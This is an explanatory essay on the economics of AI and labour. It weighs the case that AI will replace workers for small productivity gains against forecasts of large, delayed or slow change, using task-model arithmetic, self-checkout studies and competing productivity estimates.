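# Will AI mostly replace workers without raising productivity much?

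## What low-productivity substitution means

Low-productivity substitution means replacing workers with technology that saves little money and adds little output. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) called such technology "so-so" in *Automation and New Tasks*, and the phrase "so-so automation" is still used.

Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will mostly replace workers without raising productivity much. Some expect firms to use AI mainly for work it does only slightly more cheaply than people, which would put many people out of work and barely raise output. Others expect large gains, gains that come only after firms reorganise, or slow change in both jobs and output. They disagree partly about how good AI is, what it costs and which work firms will give it, and partly about how an economy responds once firms have replaced people. The theory of that response is older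 than today's AI systems and can be written in a few lines of arithmetic.

### A shop with self-checkout

A supermarket might replace most of its staffed tills with self-checkout machines, so that shoppers scan and bag their own groceries while one employee supervises. It would then employ fewer cashiers, spend part of the saved wages on the machines, and sell roughly the same groceries as before. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, give self-checkout as their example of so-so automation. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024), in *Pseudo-Automation*, doubt that it is automation at all, since most of the cashier's work passes to unpaid, untrained customers.

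For some retailers, it is doubtful that self-checkout even saves money. The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, a report by researchers at Harvard, traces the machines back to Kroger supermarkets in Atlanta in 1986, when the hope was to lower labour costs and shorten queues. Machine errors, theft and false alarms followed, and stores still needed staff to deal with them. Target, Walmart and Dollar General have cut back their self-checkout lanes, often blaming losses and theft. Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 cashiers, too few to establish how common their experiences are, who described having to help and police several customers at once while the staffed tills filled up with the harder transactions. The Shift Project's *Impacts of Self-checkout Machines in the Workplace* (2024), based on a survey of over 14,000 workers at 135 large service firms, links the machines to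 greater understaffing, though chains that run their shops short of staff may also be more likely to buy them. *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found about 4% fewer cashiers after the machines arrived at a South Korean office-supplies chain, but only three stores had adopted them.

### The terms

Economists who study automation start from the task, a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as scanning a tin of beans. A job is a bundle of tasks. A cashier also checks ages, corrects mistakes and answers questions, and self-checkout leaves most of that work to the staff. Giving cashiers a faster scanner would instead be augmentation, which means using technology to help a worker do a task while leaving the worker in charge of it.

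Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs, both labour and capital (machines, buildings, software). The two can move very differently. If a shop replaces a cashier who costs $30,000 a year with a machine that costs $29,000 a year to own and run, sales per hour worked go up because there are fewer hours to divide by. TFP barely moves, because the shop uses almost as many resources to sell the same groceries. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the research, makes the same point about firms. When sales per worker rise at one firm relative to a competitor that pays the same wages, the firm has become more reliant on machines or skilled staff, and may be no more productive.

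The labour share is the part of income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Estimates of its level differ between data series.

Labour productivity can also mislead when customers do the work, because it counts only paid hours. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used US census records to follow petrol stations between 1977 and 1992, as drivers began to fill their own tanks. Self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump. The paper estimates that a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed four attendants with full service and three with self-service. Gallons per attendant therefore rose by a third, but drivers were doing the fourth attendant's work in return for cheaper petrol. Basker and colleagues conclude that the usual statistics overstate productivity growth at these stations. They add that true productivity may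 have risen somewhat, since stations no longer had to pay an attendant to wait for the next car. They name supermarket self-checkout as a similar change. A shop can therefore save more from self-checkout than the economy does, because it does not pay for its customers' time.

### Three effects on the demand for labour

When firms automate a task, demand for the labour that did it falls. This is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, which expands output and raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. It grows with the cost saving, whereas displacement happens even when the saving is small. A technology that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces therefore displaces them from the task while raising demand for labour in other tasks very little.

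The third influence is the new tasks a technology creates for people, which restore demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of car making in the early twentieth century. The factories mechanised much of the work, but they also needed designers, machine operators and clerks, and cheap cars brought growth in oil, steel, retailing and services. Self-checkout created few new tasks beyond minding the machines.

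### The arithmetic when capital is fixed

In the simplest task model, making the economy's output requires a large number of tasks, each of which takes the same fixed share of total spending. People do tasks worth a share s of output, and machines do the rest. Workers receive the spending on the tasks they do, so s is also the labour share.

Now a new technology lets firms automate tasks worth a share D of output. Let p be the log cost saving on each task, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old cost to the new. For small savings, p is close to the ordinary percentage (a 15% saving gives 0.16), but for large savings it is much larger (a 90% saving gives 2.3).

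Three results follow.

- Output rises by about D × p. Tasks that took a share D of all spending have become cheaper by p, so the same workers and machines can produce that much more. This is also the rise in TFP.
- The labour share falls from s to s − D, because payment for those tasks now goes to the owners of machines.
- The wage bill is the labour share multiplied by output, so its proportional change is about D × p − D/s. It grows only if p is greater than 1/s.

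If D = 5% and s = 60% (a round figure), people lose tasks that accounted for one-twelfth of their pay, which alone cuts the wage bill by 8.3%. If machines do those tasks 15% more cheaply, output rises by about 0.8% (0.05 × 0.16) and the wage bill falls by about 7.5%. If they do them 90% more cheaply, output rises by about 11.5% and the wage bill by about 3%.

The break-even point is high. With s at 60%, p must exceed 1.67, which means the machine has to do the task for less than a fifth of what the worker cost. A technology can be well worth buying and still fall far short of that. Acemoglu and Johnson distinguish between average productivity (output per worker) and marginal productivity (what one more worker would add), which is what matters to a firm deciding whether to hire. With the 15% saving, average output per worker rises by 0.8%, while the value of an additional worker falls by 7.5%.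 Wages fall if everyone stays in work, but if wages are slow to adjust, jobs are lost instead.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- Markets are competitive. Firms pass savings on in prices, and pay workers what an additional worker adds.
- A machine and a worker can each do the whole of an automated task, and only the cost differs.
- Each task keeps a fixed share of spending. In Restrepo's more general version, tasks can be complements, meaning that firms cannot easily use more of one in place of another. Cheaper tasks then take a smaller share of costs, which gives labour back part of what it lost. For a firm or industry that automates, displacement still wins and its labour share still falls.
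- The numbers of workers and machines stay the same, and no new tasks appear. New labour tasks worth a share N of output would cut the fall in the labour share to D − N.
- D is small. The formulas are approximations that worsen as automation spreads, and 5% is already on the large side. Firms that stretch a fixed stock of machines over more tasks bid up the price of machines, so the saving on the last tasks is smaller than on the first. It is best to read p as the average saving along the way, since a technology that began with a 15% advantage would lose much of it.

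The output formula is practical because it needs only two numbers. Acemoglu applies a version of it to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), multiplying the fraction of tasks affected by the average saving on each.

### What changes when capital can grow

Holding capital fixed makes sense for a year or two. Over a longer period, investors can build more machines, and economists usually assume they will keep doing so as long as they earn some constant rate of return. Under that assumption, the effect on wages changes sign.

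Automation cuts the cost of making a unit of output by D × p. Competition stops firms from keeping the saving as profit, and the rate of return on capital is constant, so the wage has to adjust. Wages make up a share s of costs, so they must rise by about D × p divided by s to bring costs back in line with prices. In the example, the average wage rises by about 1.4% with the 15% saving and by about 19% with the 90% saving. Any automation that cuts costs, even "so-so" automation, therefore raises the average wage in the long run. Restrepo traces this result to Herbert Simon in 1965 and cites Caselli and Manning (2019) among its recent treatments. It holds for any competitive economy with constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and a fully elastic supply of capital.

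The theory's conclusion depends heavily on those conditions. If investors need a higher return to fund more machines, part of the gain goes to them. If a few firms dominate a market, they may keep the saving as profit. The long run also has no set length in the theory, and a worker who loses a job at 55 may not see it.

The labour share still falls to 55%, even though wages rise, because output grows faster. With the 15% saving, output per worker is nearly 10% higher, while TFP has risen by only 0.8%. The difference comes from spending on additional machines. Rising labour productivity is therefore weak evidence against low-productivity substitution if firms have also been investing heavily.

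### Why some groups can lose for good

The average wage can rise even if the people whose tasks firms automated are permanently worse off. Suppose the workforce consists of clerical and manual workers, each group does tasks worth 30% of output, and nobody can move between the two. All of the newly automated tasks, worth 5% of output, are clerical. Capital grows as before.

With the 15% saving, manual workers' wages rise by nearly 10%, because the economy has more machines and output and their tasks are as necessary as before. Clerical workers lose a sixth of their tasks, and their wages fall by about 7%. The average wage still rises by 1.4%. Capital has already grown as much as it will, so no further adjustment will raise clerical wages. With the 90% saving, clerical workers gain about 11%, less than half of what manual workers gain. In this example, a displaced group's wages rise only if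 the saving is at least 63%.

Restrepo shows that, in general, a group's real wage can fall only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost saving is small. If clerical workers could move into manual work for a slightly lower wage, the two groups would share both the loss and the gain, and all wages would rise together. If the saving were large enough, growth in output would outweigh displacement even for workers who could not move. In practice, mobility is usually partial. Displaced workers can usually find other work, but they often have to accept lower pay than others to get it, and their arrival pushes down wages for the people already there.

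### Four possible outcomes

The output gain and displacement can each be large or small independently of the other, which gives four combinations. "Output gain" here means the gain from a given stock of workers and machines (D × p in the model), plus whatever augmentation and new tasks add.

| | Small displacement | Large displacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Small output gain** | Slow change. Firms use the technology little, or it makes little difference where they do use it. | Low-productivity substitution. Firms replace many workers and save little by it, as with self-checkout. |
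| **Large output gain** | Augmentation and new tasks. People keep most of their work and produce much more. | Highly productive automation. Machines take over many tasks, and output grows enough to raise demand for labour elsewhere, as in early car making. |

Automation alone can hardly produce a large gain with small displacement. If D is 1%, even a 90% saving adds only 2.3% to output. If most people are still doing their old work, a much bigger gain has to come from tools that make them better at it or from work that did not exist before.

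An economy can also move from one cell of the table to another. Firms may replace workers with a machine that is barely cheaper, but if the machine costs a tenth as much a few years later, the same displacement brings a much larger productivity gain. Economists who expect delayed gains from AI have something like this in mind, and they also expect firms to need time to reorganise. An economy can move the other way if automation continues while new tasks stop appearing. Acemoglu and Johnson think this has been happening in the industrial countries since about 1970.

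## The case that AI will replace workers for small gains

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has argued for years that automation can displace many workers and add little to output. Most of this work is with the economists Pascual Restrepo and Simon Johnson. They argue that machines have been taking over tasks faster than new tasks appear, and that AI is likely to continue this pattern because firms and developers have reasons to replace people even where the saving is small.

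### Displacement since the 1980s

Economists have no record of which tasks machines took over each year, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the changes from industry data. When an industry's labour share falls by more than changes in wages and the price of capital would explain, they count the excess as displacement, and when it rises by more, they count the excess as new tasks. They attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

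Displacement here is whatever the other factors leave unexplained, so anything else that lowers the labour share can be counted as automation. Growing market power or moving labour-intensive work abroad could have this effect. The data are therefore better evidence that the balance shifted against workers than that automation caused the shift.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu bases the D × p formula on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. The theorem covers augmentation as well as automation, since both make a task cheaper.

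1. **Exposed tasks: 20%.** Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 grade about 19,000 tasks from a US database of occupations by how much of the work AI could do, including software that developers might later build on it. Acemoglu counts a task only if AI could do more than half of the work in it, and weights each occupation by its total pay.
2. **Profitable within ten years: 23% of those.** Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied tasks suited to computer vision, which is software that interprets images, and estimated that automation would pay in 23% of them. In the rest it would cost more than it saved. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks, which gives 4.6% of GDP.
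3. **Saving on labour: 27%.** One experiment found that people finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT. Another found a 14% improvement among customer-service staff. Acemoglu takes the average.
4. **Saving on all costs: 14.4%.** Labour accounts for 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, and 27% of that is 14.4%.
5. **TFP gain: 0.66%.** This is 4.6% multiplied by 14.4%, and it is the total for ten years.

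An April 2024 draft by Acemoglu gave 0.71%. Adding a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, raises the published figure to 0.89%.

Acemoglu thinks even a ten-year gain of 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks have an observable result and a simple link between action and result, as in boiling an egg or checking the identity of someone locked out of an account. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because many factors interact and often nobody learns the right answer. AI then has to learn from what doctors usually do, so it tends to perform like an average doctor. Acemoglu classes about 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes a labour saving of 7% on the others, which is a guess set at half the customer-service result. These assumptions lower the estimated gain to 0.53%.

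GDP would rise by more than TFP because firms would also invest. The main estimates put the rise in GDP at 0.9% to 1.2%, or up to about 1.6% with a large investment boom. Treating all of the exposure as automation, Acemoglu estimates that the average wage would rise by about 0.8%, GDP by 1.4%, and capital's share of income by about 0.3 percentage points. Real wages might fall for women with little education.

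The estimate's main inputs are close to those of the earlier worked example, in which machines took over 5% of tasks and saved 15%. But 4.6% of tasks in ten years is not much displacement, and AI would help workers with some of those tasks rather than replace them. The estimate supports the claim of small gains much better than the claim that AI will replace a large share of workers.

### Why firms might automate for small savings

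In the competitive model behind the estimate, a firm automates only if doing so cuts its costs, and the economy saves as much as the firm does. Acemoglu and colleagues think real firms automate more than firms in the model do.

Taxes are one reason firms may replace workers without raising productivity. Suppose a worker earns $30,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs $32,000 a year. Without taxes, the firm keeps the worker. If employment taxes add $4,000 to the cost of the worker but don't apply to the machine, the firm saves $2,000 by switching to the machine. The economy then spends $2,000 more to produce the same output, so total factor productivity falls. Acemoglu's essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026) therefore calls for equal tax rates on labour and capital.

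A tax advantage of this kind changes a firm's decision to automate only when the worker and the machine cost about the same, which is also when automation adds least to output. It is a good explanation for some low-gain automation but not for mass replacement, and it would matter less if AI became far cheaper than people.

Acemoglu's second reason is what developers choose to build. The essay attributes the industry's focus on automation to big technology companies' existing software and advertising businesses, a concentrated market that keeps newcomers out, an ideological attachment to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially everything people can), and technology leaders' low opinion of human skills. Acemoglu thinks imitating people wastes effort, because people reason well from a few examples and learn from each other, while AI finds patterns in enormous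 amounts of data, so each should do what the other cannot. A teacher, for example, might use a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle with which part of a lesson.

In a February 2026 paper discussed in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), Acemoglu, David Autor and Johnson call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Acemoglu does not think AI agents, which carry out whole pieces of work on their own, currently meet this standard. He told MIT Technology Review that marketing them as substitutes for people is "a losing proposition", as quoted in MIT Stone Center's *AI agents are not your coworkers*.

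Managers may also overestimate the savings from replacing staff if they underestimate what those staff know. Some firms also gain by automating the work of people they pay above the market rate, even if the machines are no more productive. Firms that lose money by cutting staff should eventually fall behind competitors, though this may happen slowly where a few firms dominate. Of the three reasons, this one has the least evidence here.

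Economists disagree about who should choose the direction of AI. Acemoglu argues that democratic institutions should steer a technology this important. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, agrees that people in AI companies build their own preferences into their systems. But he opposes Acemoglu's related proposal to confine AI to safe domains, because he thinks it would slow discovery and leave experimentation to a few. The same worry applies to steering AI towards helping workers, since nobody knows in advance which uses will help them.

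### What Acemoglu says in 2026

Acemoglu's forecast has barely changed, though AI models have improved a great deal. In June he still expected total factor productivity to rise by roughly 0.55% over a decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He also said that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. He sees creating new tasks as the better route, citing podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. In April he had rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that automation would be widespread within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

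The July essay compares AI to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems followed, and consumers got little out of the technology for the next two decades. Acemoglu expects similar difficulties in turning working AI models into useful products.

Acemoglu accepts that the models are capable. In Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (August 2026), he said one would need one's "head in the sand" to think of AI as a "stochastic parrot" (a machine that strings together plausible words), and he praised its progress in coding and mathematical proof. But he also said that the models need a lot of supervision and that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and he pointed out that employment in customer service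 has hardly moved.

That last observation also weakens the case for replacement, because if employment has hardly moved in one of the occupations where AI seemed most useful, displacement has been small there too. For now, Acemoglu describes something closer to slow change than to AI replacing workers for small gains, which he fears will follow if the industry keeps its present aims.

### How much depends on the inputs

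The savings in the estimate come from experiments in which people worked with early models, such as ChatGPT-3.5, and today's models can do far more. The experiments also measured augmentation rather than replacement, since every participant still did a task, with or without AI. Acemoglu acknowledges this and argues that the distinction matters little for productivity. But the experiments provide no direct evidence on what firms save when they replace a worker outright.

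*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the estimate of labour saved. It projects the gains from better models over ten years and estimates a productivity effect of 175%, then multiplies this by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57% to get a gain of about 20%. But someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour saves 64% of the labour, and using that figure cuts the gain to about 7%. The calculation also omits the share of tasks in which AI is profitable. Including Acemoglu's figure of 23% lowers the gain to about 1.7%, although AI this productive would surely be profitable in many more tasks than that.

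The share of tasks matters more than the saving. If AI did all the labour in Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks at no cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of only about 2.5%. If it did so in every exposed task, the gain would be about 11%. Using logarithms, which is more accurate for large savings, would raise these figures by a quarter to a half. Acemoglu also writes that only a larger fraction of affected tasks would change the result much.

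The evidence for that fraction is weak. The 23% comes from computer vision, where a firm often has to train a system for each job. A single language model can handle many jobs, so the share could well be higher. Acemoglu says that extending the figure to other kinds of AI is "not an innocuous step" and that he had no other source. In addition, a task in which AI could do half of the work counts as zero.

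MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with that of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same formula but assume that 60% of tasks are exposed to AI, that half of these are profitable to automate and that the labour saving is 40%. They estimate a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. Most of the gap comes from the share of tasks that are profitable to automate, which is 30% in their calculation and 4.6% in his.

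Progress in coding and mathematics suggests that complexity by itself does not make a task hard for AI. A program or a proof can be very complicated and still have a result that a computer can check. Acemoglu's definition of easy and hard tasks partly allows for this, and he says something similar about AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But a saving of 7% looks too low for complicated tasks with checkable results.

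### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu accepts that new tasks and products could add more than doing existing tasks more cheaply, but he leaves them out because they are hard to measure, the industry is not trying to create them, and they may require new institutions and policies. The second reason is questionable, since early car makers wanted to sell cars, and the jobs in oil, retailing and services that followed were mostly a by-product.

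He adds that some new tasks would be harmful, such as writing manipulative advertising or attacking computer systems. He cites a study in which students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but would also pay $19 a month to get everyone in their social network off the platform. He reads this as a welfare loss of 36 cents for every dollar of revenue. He estimates very roughly that such activities could add 2% to GDP while reducing welfare by 0.72%.

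The estimate also excludes faster scientific research, on the grounds that large effects are unlikely within ten years. This is harder to defend now that AI is producing new mathematics. A better reason to expect small effects is that research has bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Charles Jones on how research steps that are hard to speed up limit what AI can contribute by speeding up the others. For example, clinical trials still take years even if AI can produce a proof in days.

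Acemoglu's estimate would be lower if it subtracted the cost of reorganising firms around AI. He also cites work suggesting that digital technologies can take 20 years or more to yield benefits.

### Where is the trace in productivity?

Acemoglu made an earlier version of the argument in *Redesigning AI*, a forum in Boston Review. A critic writing there during the COVID-19 pandemic objected that mass replacement should show up in the statistics, since it raises output per hour even when the machines save little money. Instead, the critic pointed out, the 2010s were the worst decade for US labour productivity growth since the Second World War. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year from 2010 to 2019, compared with 3.1% from 1950 to 1973. Workers also changed occupations less often than in earlier decades, which is not what one would expect if machines were replacing them.

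Acemoglu and Restrepo's partial answer is that new tasks raise productivity as well as demand for labour, so a shortage of new tasks would slow productivity growth while displacement continued. They do not attribute everything to automation, since slow productivity growth is itself one of the three changes they report. Any productivity gain from automation might also be hard to detect. The rise in output per worker depends heavily on how much firms invest, and Acemoglu's forecast for AI implies a rise of at most about 0.16% a year.

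The objection is still strong against any claim that machines replaced workers rapidly in the 2010s, but weaker against the claim that too few new tasks appeared. The critic's own explanation is that worldwide overcapacity in industry reduced returns and investment, which slowed growth and left workers with few good jobs to move to. That would also depress wages, and economists cannot use aggregate productivity figures to distinguish it from a shortage of new tasks.

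## The case for large gains, delayed gains or slow change

People reject Acemoglu's forecast for different reasons. Some economists expect large gains, but only after firms reorganise. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has forecast both very fast growth and mass unemployment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change output and jobs slowly.

### Large gains that arrive late

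In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this is normal for a general purpose technology, one that spreads through most industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Besides buying the equipment, a firm has to redesign its processes, train its staff and develop new products, which takes time that workers would otherwise spend making things to sell. The firm's accounts record these workers' wages as a cost but not the new processes as an asset.

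Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve over time. It falls at first because the firm seems to produce less with the same staff. Later it rises by more than it should, because the unrecorded assets help produce output and their whole contribution is counted as productivity.

Suppose a wholesaler employs 100 people, each producing $100,000 of output a year. It decides to take orders through an AI system, and ten of its staff spend two years rebuilding the ordering process and teaching customers to use it. In the third year all 100 are back at their normal work, and output is 10% higher than before.

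| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff doing normal work | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Recorded output per year | $10m | $9m | $11m |
| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Unrecorded output per year (the new process) | none | $1m | none |
| True productivity (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | about 107 |

The firm has spent $2m of staff time on the new process. If an asset of this kind has to earn 15% a year to cover wear and a normal return, then $0.3m of the extra $1m in year 3 is the return on that investment, and the other $0.7m is a real productivity gain. Measured productivity fell 10% and then jumped 22%, while actual productivity held steady and then rose about 7%.

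A firm that spent the same two years on a failed project would record the same fall in productivity. A fall is therefore not evidence that a rise will follow, and anyone who uses the J-curve to explain disappointing figures needs separate evidence that firms are building something useful.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for how much official figures understate yearly TFP growth. It multiplies the hidden spending that goes with each dollar of recorded investment in the technology, that investment's share of output, and the gap between the growth rates of the investment and the capital stock. If recorded AI investment is 1% of output, each dollar comes with $2 of hidden spending, and investment grows 20 percentage points faster than the stock, the understatement is 0.4 percentage points a year. Once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the understatement disappears,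 even if the hidden spending continues.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate hidden spending from share prices. When investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the researchers treat the excess as the value of assets that the accounts leave out. Among US listed companies between 1961 and 2017, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with roughly $2 to $3 of market value. In their 2021 version, counting the hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software makes the level of US TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. The method assumes that investors value companies correctly. Market power or excessive optimism can also raise share prices, which would make the hidden assets look larger than they are.

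This is much better evidence about computers than about AI. US growth slowed from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017, a difference worth about $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies were then investing $26–39 billion a year in AI, so explaining the whole shortfall would take $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden spending for each of those dollars. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms invested much less in AI. In a later revision, they found that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing.

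*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data in which most early adopters of industrial AI suffered disruption in the short run and improved in the medium run. Industrial AI differs from the language models now spreading through offices, so the data only indirectly support a J-curve there.

### Different numbers in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, also expect a delay while firms reorganise. Using Acemoglu's formula, they get 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, about ten times his own estimate. The table shows how the ten-year total in Acemoglu's April 2024 draft changes when one input changes at a time.

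| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's draft | 0.7% |
| Exposed tasks are 60% of the economy instead of 20% | 2.1% |
| AI is profitable in 50% of exposed tasks instead of 23% | 1.5% |
| AI saves 40% of labour instead of 27% | 1.0% |
| All three changes | 6.8% |

The exposure figure matters most and is also the weakest. Aghion and Bunel take it from a study that scored the abilities an occupation requires rather than its individual tasks. The study measured shares of tasks, not shares of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. Studies that scored tasks directly found exposure of about 19–20%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

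Their case for raising the profitable share is stronger. Using Acemoglu's 23% for the whole decade assumes that AI will get no cheaper. The computer-vision study it comes from also estimated that if costs fall by 22% a year, one estimate of the recent decline in the price of computing, AI would become profitable in about half of the tasks within ten years. If costs fall by 50% a year, it would become profitable in about 80%. But computing is only part of what a firm pays for, and the cost of adapting a system to the firm's own work may fall more slowly.

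The labour saving contributes least. Aghion and Bunel include the programming experiment in their average, and for customer service they use the gain after three months, which was about 25%.

The formula gives 0.07 points a year with the lowest value for every input and 1.24 with the highest. With a range that wide, it is more useful for showing what the disagreement is about than for settling it.

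As a check, Aghion and Bunel compare AI with earlier technologies. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 and by 3.1% a year in 1921–1932, as factories electrified. They take the difference, 1.3 percentage points, as the gain from electricity. The same calculation for computers in the United States gives 0.8 points. The method assumes that the technology caused all of the acceleration, although Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from the First World War. These figures are for labour productivity, so they aren't directly comparable with the TFP estimate.

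The timing is even less certain. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Counting from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, they expect the gains from AI to arrive in the next few years. The same lag measured from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

Aghion and Bunel think the productivity boost would fade once the whole economy had adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, an effect they leave out. They also warn that the few large companies that already control much of the data and computing power could keep out the new firms that would spread the gains.

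Other estimates are similar. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year by applying the same framework to data on how people use its Claude models. People choose to use Claude where it helps them, so the savings may be larger in these data than in other tasks. In a talk listed by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, the economist Jonathan Haskel put the long-run gain in labour productivity at up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, after allowing for hidden investment. Aghion and Bunel argue in *Ignore the doomsayers* that AI can increase both growth and employment.

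### Large gains and large displacement

Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In one scenario he considered very possible, the economy grows by 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. Anthropic's data showed that people were then using its models mainly to augment their work, but Amodei expected firms to shift to automation within a couple of years or less. He asks critics who accuse him of advertising his product to consider what happens if he is right.

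Amodei set out his reasoning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which starts with the history of farming. Machines first sped up parts of a farmer's work, then took over whole parts of it while farmers did more of what was left, and finally did nearly all of it, after which people moved to factories and offices. Amodei doubts that people will recover the same way this time, for four reasons.

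- AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did. In two years models went from barely finishing a line of code to writing nearly all of the code for some engineers.
- It covers a wide range of mental work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar abilities, so a graduate shut out of one could once have moved to another. AI may disrupt all of them together, and it may also be good at whatever new jobs appear.
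- It seems to be moving up from less skilled to more skilled work. It could therefore displace people according to general ability, which retraining does little to change.
- Developers find out what a model does badly and train the next one to do it, so the gaps that usually leave work for people may close quickly.

In the task model, a large cost saving raises wages even for most groups that lose some of their tasks, once investment has caught up. Fast growth with mass unemployment therefore requires AI to take over nearly everything some people can do, as Amodei argues in his second and fourth reasons, or to displace them faster than they can find other work, as he argues in his first. He suggests that GDP might grow by 10–20% a year, so the future he fears is nothing like "so-so" automation.

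Dario Amodei sounded more optimistic in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% grows to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. Fortune (2026) describes this as a moderation of his views. But his January essay gives the same example as a stage that ends when machines can do the rest, and in May he again warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. He seems to have changed his emphasis more than his forecast. Lichtenberg suggests that he may have learned something new, or that the old message had become politically costly.

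When AI does 90% of the work, the number of people needed for the remaining 10% depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose that labour is a firm's only cost, AI does its 90% for free and competition cuts the price by 90%. Each worker now produces ten times as much, so the firm keeps all its staff only if it sells ten times as many units. If it sells three times as many, 70% of the jobs disappear. If it sells thirty times as many, employment triples. Customers who save money on one product will spend it on others, which creates work elsewhere, though not necessarily for the same people.

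### If AI could do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a task model to study an economy with AGI. He assumes that AI can do any valuable work given enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Restrepo has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which the economy must expand to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it doesn't need to expand. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, because otherwise growth would be limited by how much of it people could do. People can still do this work alongside AI, and their work is worth as much as the compute needed to replace them.

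Suppose there are 100 workers, one unit of compute can do the work of one worker, and each worker or unit produces $50,000 of output a year. With 100 units of compute, output is $10 million and workers receive half of it. With 9,900 units, output is $500 million and workers still receive $5 million, so the labour share falls to 1%. Wages haven't changed, and workers benefit from the growth only if they own some of the compute or the government shares out the proceeds.

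Supplementary work does not free wages from the limit set by automation. Firms leave some of this work to people because wages for it are too low to justify using scarce compute, so pay stays below the cost of automating it.

Restrepo also shows that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI, because workers could then earn more by producing among themselves in the old way. Some kinds of workers could still earn less, and the argument is weaker if workers producing on their own would have to compete with AI for land or energy. The model also has everyone able to find work at the going wage. Amodei is more pessimistic about pay because he thinks that once AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with them could make them not worth hiring.

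The path to this economy depends on what is scarce. If compute is scarce, AI takes over a task only when it becomes cheap enough, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but better algorithms are scarce, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Affected workers' pay can then drop suddenly, and total wages can fall for a time if the productivity gain is small. Low-productivity substitution could therefore be a stage on the way to very large gains. Restrepo gives no dates, and the long-run result is not a forecast for the next few years.

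### Slow change in both output and jobs

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy as electricity and the internet did, at a pace that people and institutions largely set. They call those technologies normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

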